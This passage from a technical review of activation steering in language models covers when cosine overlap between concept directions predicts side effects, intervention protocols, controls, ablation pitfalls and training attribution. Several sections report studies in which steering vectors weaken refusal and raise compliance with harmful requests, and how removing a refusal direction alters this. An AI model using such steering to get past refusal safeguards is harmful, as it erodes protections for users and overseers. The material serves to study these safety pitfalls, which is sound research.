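Raj concludes that geometry gives some information about the direction of a transfer but does not determine its size. The contrast between 0.29 and 0.04 is weaker evidence than it looks. If two normally distributed quantities centred on zero have a correlation of 0.3, their absolute values correlate at only about 0.08, so one weak linear relation could produce both figures. Either way, choosing the pairs with the largest absolute cosines would not identify the pairs with the largest transfers.

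Transfer also depended on depth. Its absolute size averaged about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the models, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths. A cosine from a single layer can't show whether steering has much effect at that layer.

A transfer measured on the test's two-answer questions may not carry over to ordinary use, where models write free text. When Raj let the models write freely, steering towards sycophancy increased it and steering away reduced it, as intended. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score.

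### A larger test on free text

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured transfer in written answers across 67 behaviours. They used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and steered only along the 47 to 52 directions per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. For each direction, the model answered 96 prompts at five steering strengths, with four samples at each. A separate language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. They defined transfer as the slope of the score against steering strength.

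Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant transfer, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. Side effects between two behaviours are therefore common.

Ong and colleagues tested whether the cosine predicts these transfers by fitting a straight line to all the pairs that did not involve a given behaviour, then using it to predict the pairs that did. The ordinary cosine explained 6% of the variation in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several corrected versions explained 22%, 23% and 19%, respectively. Whitening helped in both Gemma models but not in Qwen, so a researcher would have to measure the transfers before knowing which version to use.

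Measurement noise does not explain the poor predictions. When the team repeated the calculation on separate halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two tables of transfers ranged from 0.73 to 0.86.

One cause is that transfer can be asymmetric, as the gradient formula allows. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant transfer in both orders, the two transfers had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No symmetric measure of similarity can predict both results, even after correction.

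Another cause is that behaviours differ in how easily they change. The target behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of transfers, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. In terms of the formula, some behaviours have long gradients, so a push in almost any direction affects them. The cosine between two concept directions does not measure the length of a gradient, which may also be why the absolute cosine did so badly in Raj's test.

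Ong and colleagues then built a predictor that resembles the gradient formula. From ordinary, unsteered text, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the steered layer. They also trained a probe r to read the target behaviour at the later layer. Their forecast for steering along v is

(Wv) · r = v · (Wᵀr)

The right-hand side has the same form as a · g, with Wᵀr as an estimate of the gradient. It uses a direction for the steered behaviour and a probe for the target behaviour, so this forecast, unlike the cosine, can change when the two behaviours are swapped.

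The rank correlation between predicted and measured transfers was 0.27 to 0.39, depending on the model and on whether the team held out the steered or the target behaviour. The correlation for the ordinary cosine was 0.14 to 0.28. Among the 10% of transfers predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

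These forecasts improve on the cosine but leave most of the variation unexplained. When Ong and colleagues replaced Wv with the actual change in the later activation, the correlations rose only slightly, to between 0.27 and 0.45. They conclude that most of the remaining error comes from the probes. This fits a general problem with using a concept direction to predict transfer. A probe also detects what accompanies a behaviour, which may differ from what produces it.

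A single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in each model's table of transfers. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) similarly found that the vectors for five traits in a tool-using model all mainly made it act more autonomously and defer less to the user. The vector for persistence, for example, raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52. Two behaviours can therefore have a functional link merely because both depend on a general tendency, such as writing more or asking fewer questions.

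### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Some researchers make steering vectors orthogonal before combining them, so that each affects only its own trait. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends this but says it does not eliminate interference. Hahm and colleagues also found interference with their rubber-duck character. After they removed the overlap between its style direction and the direction for discouraging friendships, the style direction still led the character to discourage friendships.

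When two directions are orthogonal, removing an activation's component along one leaves its component along the other unchanged at that layer. Later layers can still make the second component depend on the first. Suppose the directions are the two coordinate axes, the activation is (2, 1), and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving (2, 2). If we remove the first coordinate before that layer, the activation is (0, 1) and the layer adds nothing, so the second coordinate ends up at 1 instead of 2.

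In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied two orthogonal directions that both influence refusal in Gemma 2 2B, one of them the usual difference in means. They found that ablating either direction weakened the expression of the other in later layers. They measured expression as the cosine between the direction they had not ablated and the model's activations at every layer, using 128 harmful requests.

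They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set:

- the cosine between the activation and λ is the same whether or not we ablate μ
- the cosine between the activation and μ is the same whether or not we ablate λ

The comparison covers every layer, so it includes indirect effects that pass through the network's nonlinear steps. When Wollschläger and colleagues added this condition to their search, they found a direction that barely affected the expression of the difference-in-means direction and was barely affected by it.

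This standard is closer to a functional test than orthogonality is, because it requires an intervention. But it concerns how strongly the activations express each direction, not what the model does. Both directions in the independent pair still influenced refusal, so two directions can affect the same behaviour even when changing one doesn't alter how strongly the activations express the other.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that produce code

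In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model from 2024, more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors each make the model answer in computer code when added at layer 8. The search starts with one such vector. Gradient descent then looks for another vector, orthogonal to all those already found, that leads to nearly the same average activation at layer 16. The activation space has 2,048 dimensions, and the vectors mostly keep producing code until somewhere past the 800th.

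A simple explanation is that the later layers are nonlinear, and a nonlinear function can send orthogonal inputs to nearly parallel outputs. Activations at layer 16 have high cosines with one another after steering at layer 8 with different code vectors, but low cosines after steering with random vectors. The high cosines are expected, because the search selected the code vectors for similar results at layer 16. They still confirm that two orthogonal directions in one layer can lead to almost the same state eight layers later.

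A linear effect might also explain part of the result. Suppose code depends on a single direction d at layer 8. The squared cosines between d and orthogonal vectors cannot add up to more than 1, so 800 such vectors could each have a cosine of up to 1/√800, or about 0.035, with d. Such a small component would have an effect only if the vectors were long. The original vector had a length of 7 and the later ones about 20, and the later ones that were tested at a length of 7 stopped producing code.

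This linear account can be tested with random vectors. In 2,048 dimensions, the typical cosine between random vectors is 0.022, and about one random vector in twenty has a cosine above 0.035 with any given direction d. If the account is complete, roughly one in twenty random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code. If far fewer do, the search has found something more specific than a small component along d.

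These vectors show that two directions with a cosine of zero can have the same effect on behaviour. They don't show that the model stores the concept of code 800 times. Gradient descent can find inputs that training never produced, so the model may never use most of these vectors on ordinary text.

### Features that track one concept but change several

The directions in the last two examples came from searches designed to find them. Mueller and colleagues, who found that features tracking a single concept could alter several, instead used standard interpretability methods on data with known labels. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also set how often two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

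Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They gave the features a disentanglement score, which is 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally useful for predicting all of them. Scores were high for every kind of autoencoder, although each concept was usually spread over several features. Based on these results, they expected steering a feature to affect only its own concept.

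For each value of a concept, such as past tense or positive sentiment, they steered the feature that tracked it best. They then measured the change in every concept with probes at the final layer. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = effect on the feature's own concept ÷ sum of its effects on the other concepts

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models, autoencoders and levels of correlation in the training data, so in every setting the combined side effects were typically larger than the intended effect. Each side effect could still be modest, because the sum covers seven to nine values of other concepts. With eight such values and a selectivity of 0.5, the average side effect is a quarter of the intended one. Some features were much more selective than average, with values as high as 1.29.

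Mueller and colleagues also checked whether the features interact. They steered two features separately, added the two changes in a concept, and compared the total with the change from steering both at once. The total predicted the combined change almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case. The features therefore acted separately, but each still changed several concepts.

The gradient formula explains how both results can hold. Steering along a₁ and a₂ together changes the score by (a₁ + a₂) · g = a₁ · g + a₂ · g, the sum of the separate effects, whatever their sizes. Additivity suggests that the response is close to linear, but it doesn't show whether a₁ · g is zero, as selectivity requires.

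The experiment has limits, some of which the team acknowledges. The sentences were simple and covered only four concepts, both models are small and old, and the team measured the outcome with a probe on the final layer instead of in generated text. But the artificial data made the concepts easier to separate, so messy labels are unlikely to explain the poor selectivity.

### When overlap does predict side effects

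In some cases, the cosine gives the right sign for the effect and a rough idea of its size. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality control, reports a cosine similarity of 0.60 between the vectors for nervousness and carelessness. Steering the model towards nervousness increased its carelessness by 18% as much as its nervousness. If each trait's gradient pointed along its own vector and the two traits were equally easy to change, the figure would be 60%.

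The strongest positive result comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They extracted steering vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and claims of self-awareness, in six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. For each vector, they measured how much steering changed how often the model complied with harmful requests, and compared this change with the cosine between the vector and a refusal direction.

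In the main test, the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. With plainly worded harmful requests, it explained 61% to 92% across all six. Vectors pointing along the refusal direction made the models refuse more, and vectors pointing against it made them comply more.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the Qwen models harmless requests. Steering along the vector for self-awareness, which had a negative overlap with the refusal direction, reduced mistaken refusals. Steering along the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which had a positive overlap, increased them sharply.

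The cosine did much better here than in the tests by Raj and by Ong and colleagues, probably in part because of how Li and colleagues chose the refusal direction. They calculated a difference in means at each layer and kept the candidate that best controlled refusal when they intervened on it. This favours a direction that later layers respond to, so the chosen direction is probably closer to the gradient of refusal than an ordinary difference in means is. If so, the cosine with that direction is a better estimate of a · g, but only because the researchers had already measured the effect of one of the two directions.

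The percentages also make these results look more precise than they are, because each regression has only nine points. With so few points, a correlation of −0.93, which corresponds to about 87% of the variation, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.99 to −0.70. The six models are not six independent tests either, because they share the same nine behaviours and four of them belong to one family.

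Li and colleagues then tested whether the overlap caused the side effect. They removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction and steered again. The average size of the side effect fell by 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so the removed part did not account for all of it.

The cosine between two directions can predict an effect almost perfectly even when their overlap causes only a small part of it. Suppose one steering vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the refusal direction and changes refusal by 5 points, 1 through that overlap and 4 through its other components. A second vector has a cosine of 0.2 and changes refusal by 10 points, 2 through the overlap and 8 through its other components. The total effect is exactly proportional to the cosine, but removing the overlap would reduce it by only 20%.

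Li and colleagues suggest that the rest of the effect may arise because refusal depends on several directions, not only theirs, or because later layers recreate the refusal component after it is removed. The results of Wollschläger and colleagues make both explanations plausible.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found more direct evidence that the usual refusal direction leaves much of the effect unexplained. They studied three steering vectors in each of three models. All of the vectors made the models comply more with harmful requests on average. Removing the usual refusal direction from the vectors undid 13% of the increase in Qwen2.5-7B, 15% in Llama-3.1-8B and 45% in Qwen2.5-14B.

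They then used optimisation to find a different direction to remove from the steering vectors, one that would restore refusal and preserve the intended effect. Removing it undid 93% of the increase in compliance with harmful requests in Llama, and made the steered Qwen models less compliant than they were without steering. The vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average. Most of the side effect could therefore be removed while largely keeping the intended effect, but the cosine with the usual refusal direction would not have identified the part to remove. In the Qwen models, the altered vectors strengthened refusal, so the procedure did more than cancel a side effect.

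Ong and colleagues tested whether a steering direction's cosine with a refusal direction predicts the effect of steering on refusal, and found that it did not. In three versions of the test on Gemma-3-4B, the correlations were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.24, none distinguishable from zero with 26 behaviours. They conclude that a low cosine with a refusal direction is not evidence that steering is safe.

The two teams' results are compatible because their tests differed. Li and colleagues selected their refusal direction for its control over refusal and measured compliance with harmful requests. Ong and colleagues used a standard difference in means and averaged a refusal score over six sets of prompts, most of which were unlikely to elicit a refusal. They also tested a different model and a much wider range of behaviours. Testing both refusal directions on the same model and prompts would show how much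 of the disagreement comes from the choice of direction.

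## Which interventions would confirm or refute a link?

A measured transfer from concept A to concept B could have several explanations. The push may have disturbed the model in general, or the direction for A may contain some of the direction for B. A set of interventions can separate these explanations if each intervention could produce a result that counts against the link.

### A protocol for two concepts

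Let a and b be unit vectors for the directions of A and B at the same layer. The protocol has five steps:

1. Steer along a and measure B, then steer along b and measure A. It counts for a link if B changes more than it does under control directions, and changes the other way when we steer against a. It counts against a link from A to B if A's own behaviour changes clearly and B's does not. A link can run one way only, so the two results need not agree.
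2. Ablate a and measure both behaviours on prompts that normally produce both, then do the same with b. If ablating a weakens B, the model normally relies on A to produce B. If B stays the same, it probably doesn't, even if steering along a can change B.
3. Remove the component of a that lies along b, and steer again. If B still changes, the link does not depend on the overlap between the directions. If B stops changing, the overlap carried the transfer, and step 4 shows whether this counts for a link.
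4. Steer along the shared component alone. It counts for a link if both behaviours change, and against one if only B does. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a and b exchanged.
5. Add a third concept that should have nothing to do with A or B. It counts for a specific link if A affects B but neither affects the third concept. If every direction changes every behaviour, the effects are general.

For steps 3 and 4, we can write a = cb + r, where c is the cosine between a and b, and r is the part of a at right angles to b. If the model's response is roughly linear, steering along r changes B by

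T(A→B) − c × T(B→B)

where T(B→B) is the effect of b on its own behaviour at the same strength. The overlap therefore explains the whole transfer only if T(A→B) equals c times T(B→B).

The shared component cb is a weaker push along b, so it will almost certainly change B. The useful test is whether it also changes A. If A stays the same, a combines a part that produces A with some of b, perhaps because the two concepts occurred together in the examples. Steering along a then changes B only because a contains some of b.

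Step 2 should also include prompts that lack A, where ablating a should have no effect. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to image models by removing a concept's direction from images without the concept and measuring how much the model's performance on its main task drops. Directions from one kind of linear classifier separated concepts best and were the closest to orthogonal, but removing them still reduced performance somewhat.

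### Reading a table of effects

Suppose we steer along the directions for caution, apology and formality, one at a time. This invented table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that show each behaviour. Rows are the directions we steer along, and columns are the behaviours. When we steer along random directions instead, 95% of the changes lie between −4 and 4.

| Steered direction | Caution | Apology | Formality |
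|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | +40 | +18 | +2 |
| Apology | +3 | +36 | +1 |
| Formality | −1 | +2 | +44 |

Each direction strongly changes its own behaviour, so the small effects elsewhere are not due to ineffective directions. Steering towards caution makes apologies much more common, but steering towards apology leaves caution within the random range. The table therefore supports a link from caution to apology but gives no evidence of the reverse.

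Caution and formality show a double dissociation, because steering along each direction changes its own behaviour but not the other. If we had steered only towards caution, formality might have stayed the same merely because it is hard to change. We can rule this out because steering towards formality did change it (44 in the last row).

The idea comes from neuropsychology. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) applies it to two disturbances of equal size, one that rotates activations and one that changes their length. Rotation damaged the model's general text prediction up to 42 times as much as changing the length did. But changing the length reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for rotation. Since each disturbance did more damage on a different task, the results can't be explained by one task being more fragile,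 and direction and length probably have partly separate roles.

We can also check whether overlap explains the link in the table. If the cosine between caution and apology is 0.2, overlap accounts for 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 of the 18 points, and about 11 should remain after we remove the overlap. If the formality direction had raised apologies by 16 points instead of 2, the 18 points would be weak evidence of a link, because steering towards other concepts would also easily produce apologies.

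In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on Qwen3-30B. They compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and flattering the user. The questions were arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew. The directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in early layers but only about 0.07 by layer 25. Steering along each direction strongly changed the matching behaviour and changed the other two very little, even after the team removed the components along the other directions.

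However, the main test could have missed a link between the two kinds of agreement, because without steering the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering towards false agreement therefore could not have raised true agreement, and steering against true agreement could not have lowered false agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues report the same separation on two harder benchmarks, one of which drops the requirement that the model know the answer. Researchers should run such tests on prompts where every behaviour can both rise and fall.

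### What each control direction excludes

Random directions of the same length as a test whether any push of that length would have changed B. But two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match directions by how much they change the model's output on unrelated prompts. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when steering leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. For a small push αv,

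disturbance ≈ ½α² vᵀFv

where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a push in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, the first needs half the strength to cause the same disturbance.

A researcher can use directions from shuffled labels to test whether the kind of text or the extraction method, rather than the concept, causes the effect. The researcher randomly swaps which member of each pair counts as having the concept, recomputes the difference in means, and rescales it.

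Luo and colleagues tested a direction for resisting sycophancy in Qwen3-14B against 320 random directions and 320 shuffled directions, all matched for disturbance. The real direction raised the log-odds of the intended answer by 4.23. Random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, and none reached 4.23. Four shuffled directions did, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.016, above the preset threshold of 0.01.

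Shuffling is a strict control partly because it does not fully remove the concept. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and u the unit vector along their mean. With n pairs, a shuffled mean has a typical component of rms(dᵢ · u)/√n along u and a length of about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. Its typical cosine with the real direction is therefore

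rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more pairs does not help. The formula gave 0.61 for this direction, and the measured value was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions. All four shuffled directions that beat the real one had cosines above 0.8 with it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines with the p-value, because failing to beat the shuffled directions may only mean that they resemble the real one.

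Ablation experiments also need controls, such as removing random directions. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested artificial damage that made models' answers resemble those of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. In one set of nine damaged models, removing the direction linked to the damage cut the average probability of the aphasic pattern to 0.001. Removing random directions cut it to 0.244, which was also enough to undo most of the impairments, so the first result alone doesn't show that the damage worked through that direction.

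### Dose, measurement and the number of tests

Researchers should steer at several strengths, in both directions. Luo and colleagues found that reversing their direction changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90, as a specific effect should. The average of 1.12 for random directions must come largely from general disturbance, because a random direction and its reverse are equally likely and a proportional response would average zero. We can remove any effect that is the same for both signs by taking half the difference:

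[effect of +α − effect of −α] / 2

This gives 4.07 for the real direction.

We must measure B in the model's output. If we instead read B with the direction b at the layer where we steer, the overlap between the two directions is enough to change the reading by α times their cosine, and we would mistake this for transfer. A probe at a later layer avoids this problem, but it may still detect B when the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

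Output scores can also mislead. If "yes" always indicates B, a direction that makes the model say "yes" more often will seem to raise B. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends applying the same steering to tasks on which the model is already at least 95% accurate. If accuracy collapses, the steering is probably pushing a particular answer. The paper also recommends comparing the steering with directly raising that answer's score.

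Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with directions meant to resist sycophancy. They tested two models, each with two scoring methods, on questions where the user was wrong and matching questions where the user was right. In all four combinations, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, but in three it lowered the score when the user was right. Steering seems to have made the models oppose the user more than it helped them correct errors.

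Testing many pairs produces false links by chance. Fifty concepts form 2,450 ordered pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 120 would seem linked even if none were. The Holm correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. However, a test with N control directions cannot give a p-value below 1/(N + 1), so a positive result among 2,450 pairs would require about 49,000 control directions. Naming the pair of interest in advance requires far fewer, as does exploring many pairs first and confirming the best ones on new prompts.

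### Activations the model never produces by itself

Steering can push activations to values that no ordinary text produces, and the model's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compared natural activations with those produced by three common intervention methods, including adding a mean difference, and found that all three clearly shifted activations away from the natural ones.

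They also built a small network in which this shift produces a misleading result. Activations for one class are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for the other are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit subtracts the sum of the last two entries from the sum of the first two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for all four natural activations.

The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. No other unit in that layer is active, so this unit alone switches the network's answer to the first class, even though it never takes part in normal classification. An experimenter looking only at the answer would conclude that the direction works as intended.

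Unnatural activations are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But Grant and colleagues point out that an intervention can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so researchers should test varied prompts. They should also measure how much activations vary along a in ordinary text. If B changes only when steering goes beyond that range, the result is weak evidence of a link in normal use.

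### Why an ablation can seem to do nothing

B may depend on A even if B survives the ablation of A, because later layers can compensate for the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads in several models, although the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

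Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a simpler account of what happens. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models of seven to nine billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. They set these neurons to a series of values on a scale λ, on which 1 is the normal value and −1 is the value for the matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution of other components to the answer, which followed a straight line between those points:

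contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Most components with negative slopes therefore oppose the main neurons even in the intact model. When an ablation weakens the main signal, this opposition weakens too, which looks like repair even though no component has switched on.

Setting a component to zero does not necessarily remove its information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, so the neutral value is 4. On the same scale, setting the activation to zero corresponds to λ = −4 for a true statement, far beyond the value for a false one. For a false statement, it corresponds to λ = 4, which exaggerates the signal that the statement is false.

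Ablating a concept direction has the same problem, because it sets the activation's component along that direction to zero. For the protocol, setting the component to the midpoint between the two classes, and to several values on either side, is safer. A steady change in B across these values is better evidence than a single ablation, whatever the ablation shows.

### Directions that detect a concept without controlling it

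A direction can identify a concept almost perfectly and still be useless for steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features from two Gemma 2 models on how well they matched the words that activated them and how strongly they promoted related words in the output (the output score). Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the layers mostly detected words, and those in the last third mostly promoted them. One feature that detected "primary" had no useful effect when steered, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". Leaving out features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

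*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes both images and text. Directions computed from images changed how the model described a picture, but directions for the same concepts computed from text worked no better than random ones.

Adding a direction that reliably detects a concept can suppress that concept. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports such directions in attention heads in three models and across five concepts. After steering with them, later attention heads responded as if the concept were absent. Reversing the sign for the heads with these directions improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

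The protocol therefore has to measure the effect of a on A as well as on B. If a has no effect on A, then finding no effect on B is not evidence for or against a link. If adding a lowers both behaviours, they move together, so the link is positive even though T(A→B) is negative. Dividing T(A→B) by T(A→A) gives the right sign whether adding a raises or lowers A.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

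An interchange intervention replaces part of a model's activation on one input with the corresponding part from another input. For a single direction v of length 1, we run the model on inputs 1 and 2, record the activations h₁ and h₂, and continue the run on input 1 with

h₁ + (v · h₂ − v · h₁)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace of activations can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

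Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in the value from a run on 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit, which normally carries the number, would give the same output. The swap along this direction works because the first unit depends on the input and the second affects the output.

The team found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences that name two people, repeat one name, and stop where the other name belongs. Swapping a direction in one layer's hidden units, found by optimisation, removed 47% of the model's preference for the correct name. Without the direction's disconnected part, the swap removed only 13.5%. Swapping all the hidden units in that layer slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, removing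 141% of the preference before the same correction and 128% after it. Figures above 100% mean that the model on average preferred the wrong name after the swap.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the correction also rejects good directions. In the copying network, the direction for the third unit is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping 5 into 1 along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains, even though Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as the one that truly carries the number.

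Wu and colleagues add that the layer direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting half of the preference matters even if few answers change, because several components usually contribute to an answer.

Because of this objection, the correction cannot settle the question by itself. The effect of swapping the whole layer is harder to dismiss, because it means the layer's normal variation does not produce the change that the single direction produces. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two parts of the layer might both carry the information and cancel each other out, though they consider this unlikely to be common. A difference in means in the residual stream is less prone to the problem, because it was not optimised to change the output. A direction found by optimisation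 needs to be compared with the effect of swapping the whole layer.

### A handle on behaviour or the model's own variable

Even a well-controlled steering result leaves open whether the model itself uses the direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain this with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions by the evidence they need. For a link between A and B, the three levels are:

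- Association: do activations that express A also tend to express B?
- Intervention: does changing A change B on average?
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, would B have been different if A had been different?

Steering tests how a model's output changes when its activations are pushed along a direction. Joshi and colleagues conclude that steering identifies a way to control behaviour, since the output changes with the strength of the push. Steering alone does not show that the direction is the model's own variable for a concept. The direction may combine several concepts, other directions may work as well, and the push may act through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

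*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment in a Llama and a Qwen model by adding random vectors at right angles to them. With ten random vectors per trait, behaviour changed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is usually considered negligible. Many different directions therefore give nearly the same result, so steering cannot show which of them, if any, the model uses.

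Joshi and colleagues suggest that the stronger claim would have more support if the direction worked on new kinds of text, affected little besides its own concept, and combined with other interventions as a model of the computation predicts. Vennemeyer and colleagues provide some evidence of the first two for their directions.

Interchange interventions are a stronger test than steering because they use values the model itself produced and test a separate prediction for each pair of inputs. To test a link from A to B, we can write pairs of prompts that differ only in A and swap the component along the direction a from one prompt into the other. If the link is real, B should change to roughly its level on the prompt that supplied the component. If A's behaviour follows the swap but B stays at its original level, that counts against the link. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share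 of pairs in which the model does what the hypothesis predicts. Wu and colleagues report accuracies around 85% in earlier work on how a language model solved a simple reasoning task.

Such a swap can still produce an unnatural activation. Grant and colleagues give an example in which activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 41% farther from the centre than any natural activation. Repeating the analysis with only the pairs whose combined activations fall within the natural range would exclude such cases. If B still changes with A in those pairs, the model's ordinary variation along a is enough to change B.

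## How can one show that training made the link?

Interventions can show that a finished model functionally links two concepts, but not when it acquired the link. To attribute the link to a stage of training, we need evidence that the stage created or strengthened it, and that the model would not have changed in the same way without the suspected cause. Comparing two published models gives weak evidence. Comparing training runs that differ in only one ingredient gives much stronger evidence but costs more.

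### Where else a link can come from

A link in an instruction-tuned model may come from pre-training. In stories and forum posts, people who are careless about money are often careless about their health too, and a base model may learn this pattern. Fine-tuning on reckless financial advice could then produce reckless medical advice without creating the link between them.

A difference in prompt format can also look like an effect of training. Developers wrap each message to an instruction-tuned model in a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. Base models usually receive plain text. If a researcher prompts each model in its usual format, any difference between the models combines the effects of training and the markers.

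Correlations in the world are another source of similarity. The sky is often blue, so a model trained on almost any realistic set of photographs will learn to associate the two. Tuning data can also contain such correlations. Requests that a model should refuse are more often about weapons than about gardening, so safety training may tie refusal to weapons. If it does, the training has strengthened that link through the choice of topics, and the same number of refusals on balanced topics might not have strengthened it.

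Four designs separate these explanations to different degrees. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One before-and-after comparison | The link was equally strong before | Format, noise and general changes in the model |
| The same, with matched format and control concepts | Format, and changes common to all concepts | Any part of the training that affects these two concepts in particular |
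| Many checkpoints, with the same controls | Causes that acted earlier or later | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Runs that differ only in the suspected cause, over several seeds | Everything the runs have in common | Whether other models would respond in the same way |

### One comparison of two models

In the simplest design, we measure the causal transfer from A to B in both the base model and the tuned one. Suppose steering towards caution makes apologies 2 percentage points more common before tuning and 18 points more common after. The tuned model may have a stronger link, or it may just respond more to steering in any direction. Comparing cosines instead of transfers adds another problem, because training can change how noisy the two directions are.

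Base models often continue a question instead of answering it, which makes some behaviours hard to count. We can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities that the base and tuned models assign to the same fixed answers. Steering each model with the other's direction also helps. If the tuned model's direction for A already changes B in the base model, the link existed before tuning.

High similarity between activations before and after training does not show that little has changed. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and compared their activations with the original model's on the same texts. The average cosine was at least 0.96 at all three layers tested. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by a vector 28% as long as either, so a concept could still have changed considerably.

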